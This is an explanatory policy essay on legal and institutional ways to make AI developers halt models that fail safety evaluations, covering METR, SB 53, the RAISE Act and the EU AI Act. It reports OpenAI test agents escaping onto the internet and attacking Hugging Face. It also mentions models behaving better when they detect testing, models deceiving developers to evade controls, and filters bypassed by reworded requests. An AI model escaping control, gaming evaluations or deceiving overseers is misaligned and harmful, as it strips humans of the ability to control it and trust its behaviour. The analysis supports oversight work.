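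A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's findings but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If METR reported a failed evaluation with similar redactions, a government that wanted to order a halt might have very little evidence beyond METR's conclusion to defend the order.

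Evaluators have also worked inside OpenAI. METR investigated a security incident there involving Hugging Face and published its report in August 2026. In October, METR published a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI later reported that it had expanded that monitoring. Outside findings can coincide with changes even when the evaluator has no power to require them, although adding monitoring is a much smaller burden for a developer than holding back a finished product.

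None of this access is very secure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators as voluntary and unilateral, so the company could presumably withdraw it on its own. The promise of external review is slightly better protected because it is part of the RSP, which management cannot change without the board.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also agreed to try to stop their AI tools from hacking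 into other systems. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, which include internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards are set.

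The accord's reported terms don't require a company to hold back a model after a bad audit. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding," which suggests that it is legally weak. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because hiring an outside auditor goes beyond policing oneself, but the reported terms still leave the release decision to the company.

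The accord could become stronger. The White House was considering making it binding, and Trump spoke of setting up a ten-person board to police AI safety. If such a board received the auditors' findings and could act on them, a bad audit result would have consequences. Otherwise, the accord mainly gives six companies a reason to buy audits, which is still useful if the auditors can publish their findings.

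### Licensed verification

Some proposals would have the state license private evaluators and give developers a reason to seek their approval. A well-known example is California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations, now often called independent verification organisations, based on their plans for reducing AI risks. An approved organisation would then have set standards, certified models that met them and withdrawn certificates from models that stopped meeting them. The attorney general could have revoked an organisation's approval if it did this job badly.

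Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries that its model caused. A private body could not have banned a model that failed an evaluation, but a developer that released one would have faced those lawsuits without protection.

This cost might be too small to prevent a release. A developer that expected $1 billion from an early release and thought lawsuits unlikely would go ahead without the certificate. If the verifier had made a mistake, the protection could also make it harder for injured people to win damages from the company that harmed them. A law that simply required certification before sale would avoid both problems, though it would need a good way to handle cases where every verifier is slow or wrong.

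SB 813 did not pass in 2025. SB 53, which California enacted that year, does not create licensed verifiers.

### Objections and replies

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and this seems right. A bank that locked out its supervisors would be in serious trouble with the agency that sent them, whereas Anthropic would face bad publicity if it locked out METR.

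The risk of bad publicity somewhat deters developers from expelling evaluators, since doing so a week before a launch would suggest that the evaluators had found a problem. But a developer could attract less attention by answering questions slowly or gradually narrowing what evaluators can see. A contract that required six months' notice before access ended would be an easy improvement, because developers would make many release decisions within the notice period. A legal right of access, which Amodei now favours, would be stronger still.

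Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to step aside. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers address some of these conflicts by excluding people who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. The rules do not exclude friends, and in a field this small it would be hard to find many experts who have no friends at the company.

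The shortage of experts is a more practical difficulty. Six people cannot closely follow everything a company of Anthropic's size does, and five other companies have just promised to hire auditors too. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. That should increase the number of experts, but Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to declare a leading product unsafe. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If the law required certificates before enough competent people were available to issue them, developers would face long queues or careless approvals.

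In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" claims about the risk of losing control of AI. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) Companies' claims about that risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

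This is a strong argument against certifying today that a model will not escape human control, but a weaker one against narrower certificates. An evaluator can check whether a reworded request gets past a biological filter, or whether a company ran the tests it promised to run. Anthropic already plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. A certificate limited to such checks would miss some of the worst dangers, but it would catch the failure in the biology example. METR ran into a difficulty with Cotra's alternative six weeks later, when Anthropic removed much of the evidence from its report.

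Short testing periods, such as SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, make all of this harder. More time with the finished model would only partly help, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that a model can do serious damage while its developer is using it internally, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors and controls the model, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. Moreover, some models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Embedding helps with the first two problems, and with the third if evaluators can see how a model behaves in ordinary work. (Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

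If evaluators had power over release, developers would also have good reason to give them early access. At present, a developer loses nothing if evaluators run out of time. If it needed their approval to launch, each week it delayed their access could cost it a week of sales.

But more access brings more security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, then in May probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A developer can reasonably worry about giving such an organisation its most valuable secrets. Having evaluators work in the developer's offices and on its machines reduces this risk, but it also makes the evaluators easier to watch and remove.

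Evaluators who can block a release would also need protection from lawsuits. Suppose a small nonprofit refuses to approve a model, the developer loses $1 billion in sales, and a later investigation finds that the test was faulty. The developer might sue. If the nonprofit approves the model and someone uses it to cause a disaster, the victims might sue. A large judgment in either case could bankrupt the nonprofit, so cautious lawyers would probably advise it not to take the job. A statute could shield evaluators who act honestly and follow accepted methods, while leaving them liable for fraud or gross carelessness. Complete immunity would go too far, because an evaluator with nothing to lose from a bad approval has less reason to be thorough.

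The objection about private power applies even to competent, honest evaluators. A few unelected people could keep a useful product from millions of users, and they might be too cautious because they would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for the product's benefits. Licensing lets the government remove bad evaluators, and a quick appeal to a public body would protect developers from unreasonable refusals. The model would have to stay off the market until the appeal was decided. Otherwise, a developer could get around a refusal by appealing and releasing the model on the same day. Developers who could choose their own evaluator would also tend to pick the most lenient, a problem that experiments on who pays the auditor have examined in other industries.

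## The case for laws that hold developers to their own published rules

California and New York have passed laws that require each developer to publish the rules it writes for dangerous models, follow them and tell the truth about them. Unlike a government requirement that frontier models be certified, these laws don't need an agreed standard or enough competent people to apply it.

### Why leave the thresholds to developers?

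Tests of frontier models go out of date quickly. A developer can revise its framework several times a year, as Anthropic has done, while a legislature can easily take a year to amend a statute. If lawmakers had fixed a threshold in 2023, developers might still be running a test that no longer measured anything useful, and nobody would have to test for dangers discovered later. Developers also know far more about their own models than lawmakers do.

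A government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma". It proposes trusting companies to design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write stricter rules.

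Some of the study's contributors have ties to the companies involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, has been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the study, has joined the California office that receives developers' reports.

This kind of law also helps developers make credible commitments. Schelling thought that the right to be sued gives a corporation the power to make a promise, and a voluntary safety framework lacks that legal backing. If the state can sue a developer for breaking its framework, employees and customers have more reason to believe the developer will follow it. A developer that does follow its framework is also less likely to lose business to a rival that publishes an impressive one and ignores it.

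The legal duty may influence directors more than the size of any fine would suggest. Delaware courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, but they do not let directors knowingly break the law for profit. If the framework is legally binding, shareholders could therefore sue directors of Anthropic or OpenAI personally for knowingly approving a breach.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the important duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to large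 frontier developers, so a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue does not have to publish one, however capable its model is.

The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

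The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines its thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses any.

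When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

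A developer does not need a transparency report for models that stay inside the company. Instead, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A failed evaluation does not count as a critical safety incident. The definition covers:

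- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury (the weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury; and
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion makes sense because otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid the most revealing tests. But it also means the state may first learn of a failed test from a quarterly summary or from the report that accompanies the model's release.

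Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million each. They apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. (SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.)

### What New York will require

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments that largely replaced it on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that they are identical, but the text of the amendments, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description only of how it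 "approaches" them. A New York court might therefore reject a vague framework that a California court would accept.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Alternative schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer chooses | The state must agree |
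| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The main difference is the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that are reluctant to disclose bad news. The office can write rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Large frontier developers pay its costs. From 2028, it will publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

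New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the act does not let the office reject one because the model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A developer that does not file a statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

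### One failed evaluation under both laws

Suppose the model in the earlier biology example belongs to a large frontier developer whose framework forbids releasing such a model unless its filters work. Testers find the weakness in the filters in February 2027, when both laws are in force. The developer has several options.

| What the developer does | Result in both states |
|---|---|
| Releases the model and leaves the framework unchanged | Violation, because it has not complied with its framework |
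| Also tells the public that it followed the framework | A further violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| Keeps the model for internal use, when the framework forbids that too | Violation, but the developer owes the state only a confidential summary of the risk |
| Weakens the framework, releases the model, and publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | No violation |
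| Weakens the framework but does not publish the change | Violation, because it has not published a required document |

The developer would owe California at most $2 million for releasing the model and lying about it. New York could seek up to $4 million if a court treated the lie as a later violation. But neither law explains how to count violations. If a court treated each day of sales as a separate violation, 100 days could cost the developer $100 million in California. That reading is possible, but a company's lawyers would resist it, and a developer could not be sure in advance that a court would adopt it.

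The developer can rewrite its framework, which is a much bigger weakness. It must justify the change, but neither law sets a standard for the justification, so "our competitors have released similar models" would apparently be enough. The developer may also be able to release the model before it publishes the new framework. A court could decide that an unpublished change doesn't count, since the law requires developers to publish the rules they follow, but the wording is ambiguous.

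Publication still has some value. The transparency report must include the results of the risk assessment, so the developer would have to disclose roughly what went wrong, and anyone could compare the old framework with the new one. The law makes it hard to break a promise secretly, and a developer that cares about its reputation might prefer to repair the filters. But the law does little to stop a developer from openly cancelling a promise.

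A modest amendment could limit weaker rules to models whose training begins after the developer publishes the change, so that a company could not rewrite a rule because a finished model had failed it. The state could grant exceptions for rules that are mistaken. The developer would still write its own thresholds, which is the main advantage of this approach.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone the power to halt a model's release. The only injunctions SB 53 mentions protect employees from retaliation. An attorney general who wanted to stop a release would have to use older, more general laws. California's unfair competition law lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or misleading practices, and New York's attorney general can seek an order against repeated or persistent illegality. Since the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to those in other laws, a prosecutor could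 argue that selling a model in breach of the developer's own framework is an unlawful practice. A court might agree, but it can't be relied on to do so before the model is on the market.

### How the bans on dangerous releases disappeared

Both legislatures first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction.

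Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones may be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill took too little account of whether a model was used in a risky setting. These concerns are reasonable, but the first applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also covers only models above a computing threshold. The second time, he accepted a law without the ban. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 as well.

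New York's change was more abrupt. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, but kept the strict 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

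Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, since "unreasonable risk" is hard to apply to a technology that nobody can measure well, and it is easier to prove that a company broke a rule it wrote itself. Yet courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to cars, drugs and surgeons. The vaguer standard would also have had a great advantage after a failed evaluation, because the developer could not have rewritten it. In the biology example, changing the framework would not have affected whether the release was legal.

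### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have special safeguards against things like deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

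OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, and decided that the model fell outside it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

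The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. But under SB 53, a judge could now reject OpenAI's reading of its own framework, which would have been final before 2026. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework itself.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can usually find a reading of a vague rule under which it complied, which is harder with a clear rule. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training a month after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, since Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a document separate from its RSP. Keeping two documents might limit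 what the state can enforce, although a court could decide that the RSP also fits the law's broad definition of a framework. Legislators could reduce the reward for vagueness by telling courts to interpret unclear passages against the developer that wrote them.

A much more serious event followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The main reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only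 if it causes death or injury.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, including work towards an AI "kill switch". The order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). An executive order directs state agencies, but it cannot by itself create SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

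The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These sound like failures that SB 53 was meant to address, but the complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. A likely reason is that Bonta wants an injunction, which SB 53 does not offer.

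The case also suggests that states have trouble getting information from developers. The attorney general says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, though OpenAI may well contest this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that OpenAI withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about. If a prosecutor with subpoenas struggles to get information, an office that mostly receives summaries will probably learn less.

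Four advocacy groups have also sued under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, so the case could end before a court considers whether the models are safe.

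### Who does the verifying?

Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a "critical first step" and want California to go further. They want the state to build up the organisations that test and assess models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect three early decisions to affect how the state manages AI risks for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and which incident reports to prioritise.

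The Hugging Face attack strongly supports the argument about incidents. A definition that usually requires death or injury will exclude many near misses, which aviation regulators, for example, use to learn about dangers before a crash. California could require developers to report any unauthorised escape from a test environment without changing its policy on thresholds.

Their phrase "trust but verify" describes the aim of SB 53 better than its contents. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a developer, repeat a test or hire an evaluator to do either. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but the law doesn't require it to involve any. In the condition d × e × L ≥ G, these laws should raise d somewhat, because a developer must now disclose its results when it releases a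 model. They also give an attorney general a reason to act. But d would rise much more if an outsider checked that the published results were true.

New York is better placed to close this gap, because its new office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. The office could begin by asking developers for unredacted frameworks and for prompt notice when a model crosses a threshold. It is less clear whether the office can require independent tests, since its rules have to carry out an act that is mainly about disclosure.

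### Attempts to replace the state laws

Congress may override SB 53 before anyone finds out how well it works. The US Constitution allows federal law to override, or pre-empt, state law, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a model for other states "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

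In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, 2026, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*). But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing anything stricter.

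New York rewrote the RAISE Act largely to match SB 53, so a developer that complies in California has little extra to do in New York. This makes these laws less vulnerable to the best argument for a single national law, which is that catastrophic risks cross state borders and companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules.

Two federal proposals from 2026 would have overridden both laws, along with a similar one in Illinois. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic circulated its own draft among congressional offices, and *Politico* published a leaked copy in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its "safety first" approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two. Both would require outside assessments of developers, which neither California nor New York does. The FRONTIER Act includes standards and licences for the evaluators,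 whereas Anthropic's draft would have let them certify themselves.

Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could have asked a federal court to block a dangerous model, but the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market, and he thought the draft would probably make a court order blocking a model harder to get than it is under existing law.

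Hashim found some good in the draft, including its provisions on security and on AI that escapes containment. Anthropic had reasons to fear giving the executive branch more power, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Requiring officials to convince a judge would protect any developer from a vindictive official. But a law written mainly to keep officials from misusing the power to stop a model could also keep them from using that power when they should, and Anthropic's draft would have removed the state laws that might have filled the gap.

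Anthropic soon retreated from the draft. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, called the pre-emption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft turned ideas Anthropic had long advocated into legislative language and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino's response dealt with details and missed what was wrong with circulating such a bill at all. On 7 December Dario Amodei said that he had not read the text, that some congressional offices had requested it, and that his team had gone beyond what it was meant to do (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

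## The case for a public authority that can stop a model

California and New York can fine a developer for breaking its own rules, but neither state's AI law lets an official order a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had that power since 2 August 2026. People who favour such an authority think anything weaker leaves the developer with a choice. A developer can outlast its trustees, lock out its evaluators, rewrite its framework or pay a fine and keep selling the model, but it cannot lawfully sell a model that the government has banned.

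### Why one rule for everyone matters

A developer that halts alone loses customers to rivals, even if the rivals' models have the same flaw. An authority can hold all developers to the same test. In the earlier example, going ahead was worth $1 billion to the developer. Suppose $700 million of that comes from customers who would otherwise go to a rival whose model would also fail. If the authority stops the rival too, halting costs the developer only $300 million. With d × e still at 0.2, the penalty needed to deter the developer from going ahead falls from $5 billion to $1.5 billion. The developer can still lose customers to a rival whose model passes, which gives every developer a reason to fix its filters early.

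A stop order also takes away the developer's gain, which a fine does not. How much it takes away depends on how soon it arrives. If a model earns $100 million a week and the order arrives ten weeks after release, the developer has already collected $1 billion. A licensing system, in which nobody may sell a model without prior approval, avoids this delay. Unapproved sales would also be easy to spot, because it is hard to sell a product to millions of people in secret. Training and internal use are much easier to hide, so an authority would need inspectors or informants to enforce a ban on them.

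The EU has not gone as far as licensing, so a developer may release a model there without approval, and the Commission can act only after the release.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

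Article 55 requires these companies to:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

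The biggest gap in the California and New York laws is that a developer can make a release lawful by weakening its framework first. The EU avoids this because its duty to reduce risk comes from the statute, so it still applies however the developer changes its framework. The disadvantage is that the Commission may have to show that the remaining risk was too high.

The Commission's powers come mainly from four other articles. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, restrict sales, withdraw the model or recall it. Although the article calls this a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that ignores it. The maximum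 fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission broad discretion. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can require withdrawal without meeting that condition, as long as withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still expect strong evidence, since withdrawal is the harsher measure. In practice, nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

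The Commission can also see far more than outside evaluators usually can. A procedural regulation it adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allows it to demand a model's weights and source code, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, so the developer cannot tune the model to their questions. A developer that refused access could face the 3% fine.

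### How the Code of Practice handles a failed evaluation

Article 55 does not explain how much risk is too much. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tries to fill that gap. Its part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, and a company that does not sign has to prove its compliance some other way.

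A company that signs must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The company then explains which risks it will accept and with what safeguards, leaving a safety margin in case its tests are wrong.

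The company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must fix the problem and assess the risks again. The fix may require adding safeguards, holding the model back, restricting who can use it, or withdrawing or recalling it. In the biology example, a developer whose filters failed to block a reworded request would have to repair them and repeat the assessment before release.

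As written, this is a clearer promise to halt than most developers make in their own frameworks. A familiar weakness is that the company writes the tiers and decides whether its model is in an acceptable one. But it has to defend that decision to the AI Office, which can punish it. By the day of release, the company must normally send the office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The company may not redact anything in the report except national security secrets. The code also requires testing by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

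The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, is on the list. All of these companies must still obey the Act if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU. Signing benefits a company because the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

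### From a failed test to a withdrawal order

Suppose a developer that has signed the code releases the biology model without repairing the filters. The ordinary route to a withdrawal order, and to a fine if the developer ignores the order, looks like this.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The developer's test shows that the filters fail | The code requires no report of the result before release |
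| The developer sends its Model Report to the AI Office | By the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has sent an interim report |
| The Commission demands more information | The Commission sets the deadline |
| The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and evaluates the model | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
| The developer responds to the proposed withdrawal | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is urgent |
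| The Commission requests withdrawal | None in the Act |
| If the developer refuses, it responds to preliminary findings | At least 21 days |
| The Commission imposes a fine | Within five years of the breach, or up to ten if its investigation restarts the clock |

The Commission can skip some of these steps. For example, it may not need to evaluate the model if the developer plainly admits the failure in the Model Report. A determined Commission might request withdrawal two or three months after release, but the law does not oblige it to hurry. Frontier developers now replace their models so often that the model could easily be unimportant by the time of the order. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit points out that a company can also say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. Pandit suggests requirements that would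 prevent the next incident, such as keeping models off the internet until the company has fixed its safety problems.

Under the July regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a formal case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can keep a model off the market based on a prima facie breach, meaning one that seems clear enough before a full investigation. This power suits failed evaluations well because the Commission would not have to wait for anyone to get hurt.

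The emergency route may be open to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislature did not grant. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, explicitly provides for interim measures. A court challenge does not automatically suspend the order, but the developer can ask the judges to suspend it.

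A negotiated settlement may be more common than either. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. That would help with the commitment problem, since a developer that breaks a binding commitment risks a reopened case and a fine. But a developer with a popular model on sale could also use the talks to delay a decision.

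### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission began by sending formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to the news service Agence Europe. Some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, while others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

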